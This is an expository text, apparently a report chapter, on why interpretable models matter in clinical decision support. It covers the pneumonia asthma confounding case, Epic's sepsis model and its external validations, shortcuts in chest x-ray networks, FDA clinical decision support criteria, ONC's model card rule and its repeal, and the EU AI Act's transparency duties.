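The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that predicts log-odds by adding up weighted findings. On the data from the 14,199 inpatients, the gap was about 0.02. Nobody could see what the networks had learned, but they had been trained on the same records as the rule learner, so the team assumed they also treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

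The team knew several ways to fix the asthma error, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the neural networks because it couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team decided to use only models it could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was in a single negative weight, which someone could set to zero or make positive.

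The gap between 0.77 and 0.86 probably overstates how much accuracy the team gave up. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching figures for a second dataset of 2,287 patients, where the models predicted severe complications and certain intensive care admissions as well as death. The regression scored 0.77 when fitted to all 1,601 training patients but 0.83 when fitted to only 800 of them, so the way the researchers chose its variables may have lowered its score. The rule learner scored 0.85 with just 35 rules and did not differ statistically significantly from the best network.

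### How good treatment makes patients look low-risk

The asthma rule is an example of confounding by treatment, in which patients look low-risk in the records because they received effective care. The invented figures below show how this can happen with 1,000 pneumonia patients who have asthma and 1,000 who don't.

| Patients | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | All deaths in the records |
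|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 57 of 950 (6%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |
| No asthma | 4 of 100 (4%) | 99 of 900 (11%) | 103 of 1,000 (10.3%) |

Suppose that within each row, the patients who got intensive care were otherwise like those who did not. Asthmatics then die more often than other patients when both get intensive care, and much more often when neither does. They still die less often overall because nearly all of them get it. A model that takes account of asthma but not intensive care will predict a 7.2 percent risk of death for asthmatics and 10.3 percent for everyone else. If a hospital sent the asthmatics home because of their lower predicted risk, and home care was no better than a hospital stay without intensive care, about 300 of the 1,000 asthmatics would die instead of 72.

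A regression fitted to these records would give asthma a log-odds weight of −0.39. The relevant comparison for sending people home is 30 percent against 11 percent, which gives a weight of +1.24. Setting the weight to zero would therefore stop the model from treating asthma as protective, but the model would still understate the danger.

Testing the model on patients from the same records cannot reveal this fault. The same hospitals treated those patients in the same way, so about 7.2 percent of the asthmatics among them also died, as the model predicted. An expert who changed the weight to +1.24 would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit, but its test score would fall. More records of the same kind would make the misleading figure more precise without correcting it.

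In 1997 the project's researchers, Cooper and colleagues, wrote that they had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma is a plausible counterexample. Randomly sending patients home or admitting them would have provided the ideal data, but the researchers rejected this as unethical.

The 2005 analysis also assumed that patients treated in hospital would have done equally well at home. Its best network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, 132 of whom had actually been in hospital. Five of the 394 (1.3 percent) had a severe outcome, compared with 1.8 percent of the patients whom doctors had treated at home. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following such advice in US emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year, but this estimate relies on the same assumption about hospital patients.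 They called their analysis preliminary and said that experiments would have to confirm it.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. An insurer setting aside money for next year's care wants to know how many asthmatics will survive under the care they usually get, and Caruana points out that a model that includes the pattern is more accurate for this purpose. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

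### Tests that doctors order only for some patients

Doctors' decisions also determine which data exist. The pneumonia database recorded a blood test as zero if the result was normal or if the test was never done. This included the test for blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to these records in 2015, it predicted a lower risk for patients with a zero, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

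Treating a missing test as a sign of lower risk helps a model predict deaths as long as doctors keep ordering the test in the same way. But if a crowded emergency department skips the test for a man whose kidneys are failing, the model lowers its estimate of his risk because he wasn't tested.

Orders and treatments can also reflect what a doctor already suspects. A model can score well on past records by predicting infection from antibiotic orders, but a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics has little need for an infection alert.

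### Shortcuts in medical images

An image model can make a similar mistake by relying on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training pictures but is not a sign of it. In 2018, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published tests of neural networks that looked for pneumonia in chest x-rays. About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's x-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of the two sources an x-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. One clue was the metal markers technicians place in the picture to show left and right.

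A network trained on x-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University. Knowing the hospital was almost enough to do well on the first test, because ranking every Mount Sinai x-ray above every one from the National Institutes of Health would give an AUC of about 0.86 without any information about the lungs.

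An x-ray can also show signs of treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later x-rays. Researchers who checked one network found an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, the cases in which a warning would be useful.

Ink on the skin can cause skin cancer models to flag harmless moles. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with a surgical pen before photographing or removing it. In a 2019 experiment, a commercial network flagged about 16 percent of harmless moles without ink and 54 percent of the same moles with ink.

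### Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows how several of these problems can combine. It was a logistic regression, which people can in principle read, but Epic kept it secret. In an outside test on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and had an AUC of 0.63 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The alerts also gave doctors little extra help. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

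Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins.

The timing of the predictions matters even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Some of these predictions came after clinicians had already recognized sepsis. Without them, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. It was 0.53 when they counted only predictions made before someone ordered a blood culture, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.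 Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that the model's inputs encoded clinicians' own suspicions. Epic replied that other organizations, using the model in different workflows, had published evidence that it helped patients.

The model used antibiotics as a predictor. A hospital with access to the formula could have noticed this before switching on the alerts and asked how often they would come too late, but it would still have needed its own data to find out.

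Performance also varied widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the first version, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. These studies differed in their methods as well as their patients, so differences between hospitals don't explain all of the variation.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than a regression, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When they counted only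 predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The more complex model was clearly more accurate, and most of its accuracy did not depend on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model still produces many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. These thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The model was also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and the test at Michigan excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases for this reason. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organizations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

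### Predictions that change the outcome

When clinicians act on a prediction, they can prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose the alert for Ruth, the hip patient, leads her surgeon to start antibiotics early, and she never develops sepsis. The records will count the alert as a false alarm. If this happens often, the model's AUC will fall because its alerts are preventing sepsis. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records, it could learn that patients like Ruth are at low risk. This is the same problem as with the asthma patients, except that the model's own alerts would have caused it.

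Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumors kill sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for patients who have them, and these patients lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped most.

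In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 percent of the slow group and 40 percent of the fast group survived six months, and the model's AUC was 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group falls to 20 percent. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUC rises to 0.71. A monitoring team that watched only the AUC would report an improvement.

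Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a rising AUC can mean either benefit or harm, and so can a falling one. A fall is a good sign if a hospital used to treat no one and now treats the patients at highest risk of a bad outcome, but a bad sign if it used to treat everyone and now treats only those high-risk patients. They also show that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after a hospital adopts it was no use for choosing treatments, because it changed nothing. These proofs cover a simple case in which the hospital once treated everyone alike and the new model divides patients into two groups. Real hospitals are more complicated, which makes it even harder to judge a model by its AUC.

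An alert can even influence the diagnosis used to judge whether it was correct. In the 2026 Epic evaluation, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

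### Finding these faults without reading the model

Hospitals have other ways to catch these faults, which a critic could argue make readable models unnecessary. One is causal modeling, which estimates what would happen to a patient under a given treatment. With the invented pneumonia figures, a causal model would compare patients who did not get intensive care and correctly put the risk at 30 percent for asthmatics and 11 percent for others, without anyone having to read the model. The pneumonia researchers planned something similar, with separate predictions for treatment at home and in hospital.

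Causal modeling needs records of similar patients who did not get the treatment, and sometimes there are none. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that if a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records cannot show what happens without it. Even when there are untreated patients, doctors may have withheld the treatment for reasons that nobody wrote down. For example, the 50 asthmatics who did not get intensive care might have been unusually well or already dying.

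External validation exposed both the x-ray shortcut and the weakness of Epic's first model, but it would probably not have caught the asthma problem. The pneumonia records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and if hospitals everywhere treat asthmatics urgently, the same pattern will appear in data from other hospitals.

A randomized trial is the most direct test because it measures what happens to patients when clinicians use the model. The 1997 paper proposed giving the tool to some clinicians and not others, then comparing deaths, complications and the share of patients treated at home. It described high accuracy as "necessary, but insufficient" for a useful tool. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients. Access to a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources in that trial without harming patients.

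But a trial can miss harm to a small group. If one in 100 of those 1,743 patients had been pregnant, the trial would have included about 17 pregnant women, too few to reveal even a doubled risk of death. A trial also exposes patients to any harm the model causes, which is a good reason to look for faults before the trial starts.

The pneumonia team argued for readable models because it could repair a fault only after finding it. Later work on the same data supports this argument. In the readable model from 2015, a history of chest pain and heart disease also appeared to protect pneumonia patients, presumably for much the same reasons as asthma. Caruana believes that the 1990s networks had learned this too, but nobody noticed for about two decades because the rule learner had produced no such rules.

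That discovery also shows a limit of the argument, since the rule learner was readable but showed no sign of the other two patterns. People who read one model can understand that model and find clues about the data, but they cannot learn everything another model has learned. The clues are still useful to a hospital that prefers an opaque model. It can fit a readable model to the same records, look for suspicious patterns, and then check whether the opaque model gives, say, asthmatics a lower risk.

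Readers also have to recognize a fault. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. They would not notice a false pattern that fits medical opinion, and they might delete a true one because it surprised them. Caruana told the journal that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He has long experience with such models, but he also helped develop interpretable ones, and he did not say how many of these faults reviewers find or miss.

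## What United States rules ask software to explain

A hospital must be able to see how a tool works to look for faults like the asthma rule, but no US law gives it a general right to see this. Two federal agencies have instead tied disclosure to something software companies want. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate decision support as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its advice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program for electronic health records, began requiring model cards in 2025. On October 28, 2026, it published a rule that ends the requirement.

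### The four criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Taken literally, that definition would cover nearly all clinical decision support, even vaccination reminders. Congress narrowed it in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts decision support that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets those criteria. FDA issued this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Companies must comply with the Act, but the guidance is not binding.

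The first criterion excludes software that analyzes medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors. Software may use a potassium result already in the record, but software that calculates the potassium level from the instrument's electrical signal is a device. It may also use a single blood glucose result, but not the stream from a continuous glucose monitor. The line between a single result and a pattern is unclear. The FDA counts hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not vital signs that staff take at separate visits.

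Under the second criterion, the software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, guidelines and published studies. Under the third, it must support or give recommendations to a health professional, who remains free to decide, so software that advises patients directly is a device. The fourth criterion, on transparency, requires that the professional be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

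The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include a function that flags low potassium or magnesium when someone prescribes digoxin, provided clinicians can also review the basis for the alert. But a program is a device if it estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning from symptoms, past diagnoses and the blood level of the drug, and then indicates treatment with the antidote, because its output is a specific directive and the decision is urgent. The FDA's example does not settle the status of an alert triggered by a new laboratory result rather than a prescription. Alerts of that kind worked best in the trial by Galanter and colleagues.

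Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes two buckets, exempt software and devices. A company decides for itself which bucket its product belongs in, and if it decides the product is exempt, it doesn't have to show the FDA anything. The agency can dispute that decision later. Congress also lets the FDA bring exempt software back under regulation, by a formal order after public comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

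### What the clinician must be able to review

To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that a developer provide four kinds of information, either on the screen or in the labeling.

1. The purpose of the software, including who should use it and for which patients.
2. The inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be.
3. A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It should name the general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. It should describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether they represent the clinician's own patients. It should also give the results of validation studies, including any groups in which performance varied or nobody measured it.
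4. What the software knows and does not know about the patient in question, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The first three are disclosures that a hospital could read before buying, and they are the same for every patient, while the fourth changes with each case. When Ruth's sepsis alert fired, the software had filled in a typical figure for a blood test that nobody had ordered. Her surgeon would see this on a screen built to the FDA's recommendation. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the logic applied to the patient, for instance which guideline criteria her results matched.

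The FDA's recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary. Developers don't have to publish a formula, and they may use another approach if it still lets clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA also warns against information overload and asks developers to put the details most relevant to the decision first. It notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

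A usability test can show that clinicians understood an explanation, but neither the FDA nor the AMA sets a test for whether the explanation is faithful to how the software reached its recommendation. This matters a lot for a neural network with an added explanation, but hardly at all for guideline matching, where the criteria on the screen can be the same ones the software ran, as in MYCIN.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

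The January 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the old version allowed software outside device regulation to offer only a list of treatment options. That gave developers a reason to add weaker options when a patient had one sensible choice. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could withdraw this policy without an act of Congress.

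In the examples, the promise covers software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does not cover the heart software if that software also uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established, or if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

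The 24-hour case reflects the FDA's caution about urgent decisions. In 2022 the agency dealt with urgency under the third criterion, on recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA has moved it to the fourth because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review anything. This fits the text of the Act better, since it mentions review but not speed. Covington concludes that little changes in practice, because urgent tools remain devices, and the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as "time-critical". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review pointed out that many health care settings could qualify. They also noticed that the January 6 text still mentioned urgency under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The January 29 correction deleted such a reference.

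The FDA bases its position on automation bias. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It argues that both become more likely when there is no time to consider other information. This reasoning depends on clinicians using the time they do have to check the advice, and only experiments can establish whether they will.

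### Three of the FDA's own examples

In one FDA example that passes the test, software reads a patient's diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, laboratory results and demographic details from the record, and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. The labeling identifies the users and patients, and the decision is not urgent, so the clinician has time to consult the guidelines. The developer names the inputs and sets quality requirements for them. The guidelines describe how they were developed and which studies support them. For each patient, the software shows how the data match the criteria for each treatment and reports any expected data that are missing. A kidney specialist who disagrees can find the exact source of the disagreement, such as an outdated laboratory result.

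The second tool suggests follow-up after a yearly mammogram. It reads the medical record, including the radiologist's findings but not the image itself, and its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labeling covers the purpose, users, patients and outputs, and, as with the first tool, the decision isn't urgent. But the FDA gives several reasons why the tool fails the fourth criterion. Clinicians can't tell which items from the record or the radiologist's report the software considers. They also aren't told whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The screen also doesn't show which variables influenced the recommendation.

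None of these faults comes from the use of machine learning. The developer could fix the first two by publishing more information, without changing the model. The third is harder to fix if the model is opaque, because the developer would have to add an explanation.

The third example is an alarm that analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis or stroke. The FDA classes it as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. More disclosure would not change this. Ruth's alert would be a device if it came from a secret neural network and, by the same reasoning, if it came from the four-point score that anyone can add up. The law therefore gives developers no incentive to make the logic readable for alerts where a mistake can kill within hours.

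### What follows from failing the test

Software that fails a criterion counts as a device, and its maker must follow the FDA's device rules unless the agency has chosen not to enforce them. Most makers of AI devices seek clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk can use a separate route called De Novo. In 2024, the FDA used this route to authorize a sepsis tool from the company Prenosis that estimates risk from up to 22 measurements.

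The FDA does not require any particular type of model, whether or not the software counts as a medical device. Two of its example tools, one for cancer and the other for depression, rank approved treatments in the same way, by searching a database of clinical studies for outcomes in similar patients. The cancer tool is not a device because it identifies the full reports of the studies, summarizes the strength of each one, and shows which of them best match the patient. The depression tool is a device because it does not make the full reports available or point out the closest matches, and it leaves out the warnings on the drug labels.

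Still, a developer who implements a guideline has an easier time. An expert panel has already written the account of the evidence, and the developer only has to link to it and show the match. The developer of a fitted model has to describe the data, the validation and the influential variables from scratch, and may prefer to keep some of this from competitors. The FDA also favors information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The developer of a model that finds a new predictor has no such source to cite. This preference makes sense if the concern is spurious patterns like the one about asthma. But it protects against errors in fitted models better than against errors in guidelines, and it gives companies a reason to build tools of the kind that Kwan and colleagues found to have a small average benefit.

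### What cleared devices disclose in practice

The public record suggests that devices reviewed by the FDA do not come with more information than products that avoided review. The agency publishes a summary of each device it clears, and several research teams have examined the summaries of AI devices to see what a buyer could learn from them.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021) covers 130 devices from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which test a device on existing data. The summaries of 93 devices did not report an evaluation at more than one site. Testing at a single hospital had concealed the fault in the pneumonia x-ray networks. The summaries of 59 devices did not give the number of patients or cases evaluated, and only 17 devices had results for demographic subgroups.

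Later reviews found much the same. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) covers 692 devices. Only 3.6 percent of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, about 18 percent gave their ages, and fewer than half gave detailed performance results. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) gave 1,012 devices an average score of 3.3 on a 17-point scale of what their summaries disclosed. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine learning practice in 2021.

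These figures cover only what the public can read. FDA reviewers see far more than the summaries contain, and manufacturers may tell customers things they leave out of public documents. Most of the devices also analyze images, so they are a poor sample of decision support. Even so, the figures show that developers who accept device regulation can explain their products to the FDA and tell clinicians much less, which is odd because developers who want to stay outside regulation have to explain their products to clinicians.

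### Model cards in health records

ONC's program covers software that the FDA may never review. Certification is voluntary, but providers need a certified electronic health record system to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments, so by 2024, 99 percent of hospitals and 91 percent of physicians reported having one.

In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added duties for what it called decision support interventions. ONC divides these into predictive and evidence-based interventions, much like the division between fitted and hand-made logic. Predictive interventions rest on models that "derive relationships from training or example data", according to the definition reprinted in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Evidence-based interventions, such as alerts, are those that the software actively presents to a user and that do not fit the predictive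 definition.

Developers had to give users access to a model card for each predictive tool they supplied with their products. Akin's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* (2024) counts 31 items, or source attributes, in nine categories. These included the tool's purpose and intended patients, uses the developer warned against, the training data, steps taken to make the tool fair, external validation, performance measures, and maintenance plans. Evidence-based tools had a shorter list. Developers of predictive tools also had to analyze and reduce risks such as bias and safety problems, and review this work every year.

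The rule required developers to disclose tests, but not to carry them out. If nobody had validated a model externally, the card could say that the information was not available, and the vendor could keep selling it. With such a card, a hospital considering the first version of Epic's sepsis model would at least have known to ask about external validation. As Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, the duties applied only to developers who chose to include predictive tools in certified products. A company that sold a model to hospitals separately, without certification, did not have to disclose this information.

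### Why ONC removed them

Products with model cards reached hospitals from the beginning of 2025. In December of that year, ONC proposed removing all the source attributes and the risk management duties as part of a larger deregulation called HTI-5. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on December 28, 2026. It drops 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed to drop. But according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), it removes the model card requirements completely, for hand-made tools as well as fitted ones.

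Part of the reason was political. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI and told agencies to review what they had done under it. ONC had proposed the cards more than six months before Biden issued the order, but it acknowledged that the cards served the same goals.

ONC also argued that the cards had not worked. It said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited one, or that the cards had led anyone to remove a faulty algorithm or test one on local data. In 2024 it had predicted that transparency would help hospitals choose better sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. It now wrote that the expected benefits were not appearing, and that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would value the information.

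I find this argument weaker than it sounds. The cards had existed for less than a year when ONC wrote the proposal, and only customers could open the products that contained them, so outside researchers had little chance to study them. Vendors could have counted how often anyone opened the cards, but ONC cited no such counts. ONC based its claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards on a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to produce them. The claim is still plausible, since a surgeon with a septic patient is not going to read 31 items. But a model card is probably most useful to the committee that decides whether to buy the tool or switch it on. The committee may read the card only once, but its decision affects every patient afterward.

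Another of ONC's arguments is stronger. Vendors of certified records software complained that they had to meet strict requirements while many other technology companies selling similar AI did not. Extending the requirements to everyone would fix this, but ONC said it lacked the legal authority, so it had to choose between a partial rule and none. A partial rule can reduce transparency if it steers hospitals toward products that disclose nothing, though ONC gave no evidence that this had happened.

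ONC also expects that the change will free developers to innovate. In its impact analysis, it assumes that they will invest the savings in new technology rather than lower their prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The EHR Association (2026) was still studying the final rule when it responded, but said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

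### The objections of hospitals and California

Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). A developer can explain its model once for all its customers. If it stops doing so, each hospital has to work out what to ask the developer and compare answers that no longer follow a common format.

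California's attorney general opposed the removal in a letter of February 27, 2026. He compared a model card to a nutrition label and argued that it can reveal whether a tool is likely to give biased or incorrect results, for example by showing which patients the training data represented (California Attorney General, 2026). The comparison also supports ONC's position, since a nutrition label doesn't help people who don't read it. But labels can also influence manufacturers. A company that has to print "no external validation" on a model card has a reason to arrange some. ONC looked for benefits among people who read the cards and did not measure this effect on companies.

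Federal civil rights rules require health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use. When ONC introduced the cards, its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) said the cards would help clinicians do this. Providers still have this duty, but developers no longer have to give them the information in the cards.

Hospitals can still demand this information by contract. A large hospital system could copy the 31 items, or the AMA's list of what developers should tell purchasers, into its next vendor agreement. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and probably has no one on staff to review the answers. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise developers to check which obligations they still have under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law.

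Some older requirements remain. Hospitals will still be able to configure interventions by user role, a function described in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024). Certified software must also still support user feedback on evidence-based interventions, which could help a committee find rules that clinicians keep overriding. ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, which could be proposed before the end of 2026.

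### Generative AI and Utah's prescribing pilot

Covington criticizes the FDA's January guidance for not addressing AI, and large language models fit its terms badly. Some of the guidance's examples seem to describe tasks for such a model. In one, software drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnosis, for a clinician to revise and finalize. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this software, but it would if the software drew on information that nobody could trace to accepted sources. That condition is hard to meet for a model whose answers come from a huge body of text.

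The fourth criterion is even harder to apply to a general assistant. Unlike a guideline matcher, which has a stated purpose and a fixed set of inputs, a general assistant accepts whatever a doctor types about any patient, so it is hard to say what a validation study would have to cover. If the assistant attaches references, a clinician can use them to check the advice, which may be all the Act requires. The FDA addressed generative AI in an August 2026 discussion paper, but the paper does not change the statutory criteria.

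Utah is trying a different safeguard for software that acts without a clinician's decision in each case. The state already let Doctronic's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews the decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

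This arrangement tests the software's decisions without requiring anyone to understand its reasoning. How much it can catch depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake for one patient in 200. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 percent, so the pilot would probably pass its first stage without a warning. By the 500th patient, the chance of having seen none falls to about 8 percent, provided that the reviewing physicians recognize a mistake when they see one. That may be good enough for acne creams, but 500 patients would be too few to show that the software was safe for a drug like digoxin, where one error in 200 could kill people.

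## What European and international rules ask for

In the United States, a developer can keep software out of device regulation partly by letting clinicians review the basis for its advice. In the European Union, most software that gives advice about an individual patient is a medical device, even if its logic is easy to read. From August 2028, most of this software that uses fitted models will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight. Patients also have some rights to an explanation, but these seldom cover decisions that a doctor makes with a computer's help.

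### How decision support becomes high-risk

In a 2017 case brought by Snitem, a French association of device makers, the EU's Court of Justice held that a function of prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even though it never acts on the body. A vendor's low-potassium alert for digoxin, which can be exempt in the United States, would therefore probably be a device in Europe.

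The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upward, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to check devices. The notified body sees the technical file and the clinical evidence. Customers get instructions covering the device's purpose, intended users, performance and remaining risks. Only class III and implantable devices need a public summary of safety and clinical performance.

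Article 6 of the AI Act classes a medical AI system as high-risk if it is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. Ruth's sepsis alert would be high-risk if it ran on a neural network, because a missed case can be fatal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed that term to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so AI that only makes a device more convenient no longer counts. The change has little effect on decision support because the AI is usually the whole device.

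Hand-made tools mostly fall outside the AI Act, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The four-point version of Ruth's alert would be a device but presumably not AI. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition count early expert systems for diagnosis as AI, so MYCIN would probably qualify, while a hospital's collection of if-then alerts would not. The guidelines also list logistic regression among the methods that can fall outside the definition, so the status of many risk models is unclear. A developer who wants to avoid the Act therefore has a reason to write rules by hand, but no comparable reason to choose a fitted model that people can read.

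### Outputs that users can interpret

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is a person or organization that uses the system professionally, such as Ruth's hospital. The provider, usually the vendor, must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients and the data used to train and test it. Much of this matches what ONC required on its model cards.

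The Act does not define what it means to interpret an output. It could mean knowing that 20 percent is the chance of sepsis within a certain number of hours, and how often such estimates have been right. Or it could mean knowing why the software gave Ruth 20 percent and the man in the next bed 4 percent. An opaque model with good instructions can satisfy the first reading but not the second. The Act requires the instructions to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", which suggests that a system may have no such features.

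Article 13 does not require providers to use an interpretable model, publish a formula or show that an added explanation is faithful. Technical standards could make its transparency duty more precise, but the EU cited their delay as one reason for postponing that duty.

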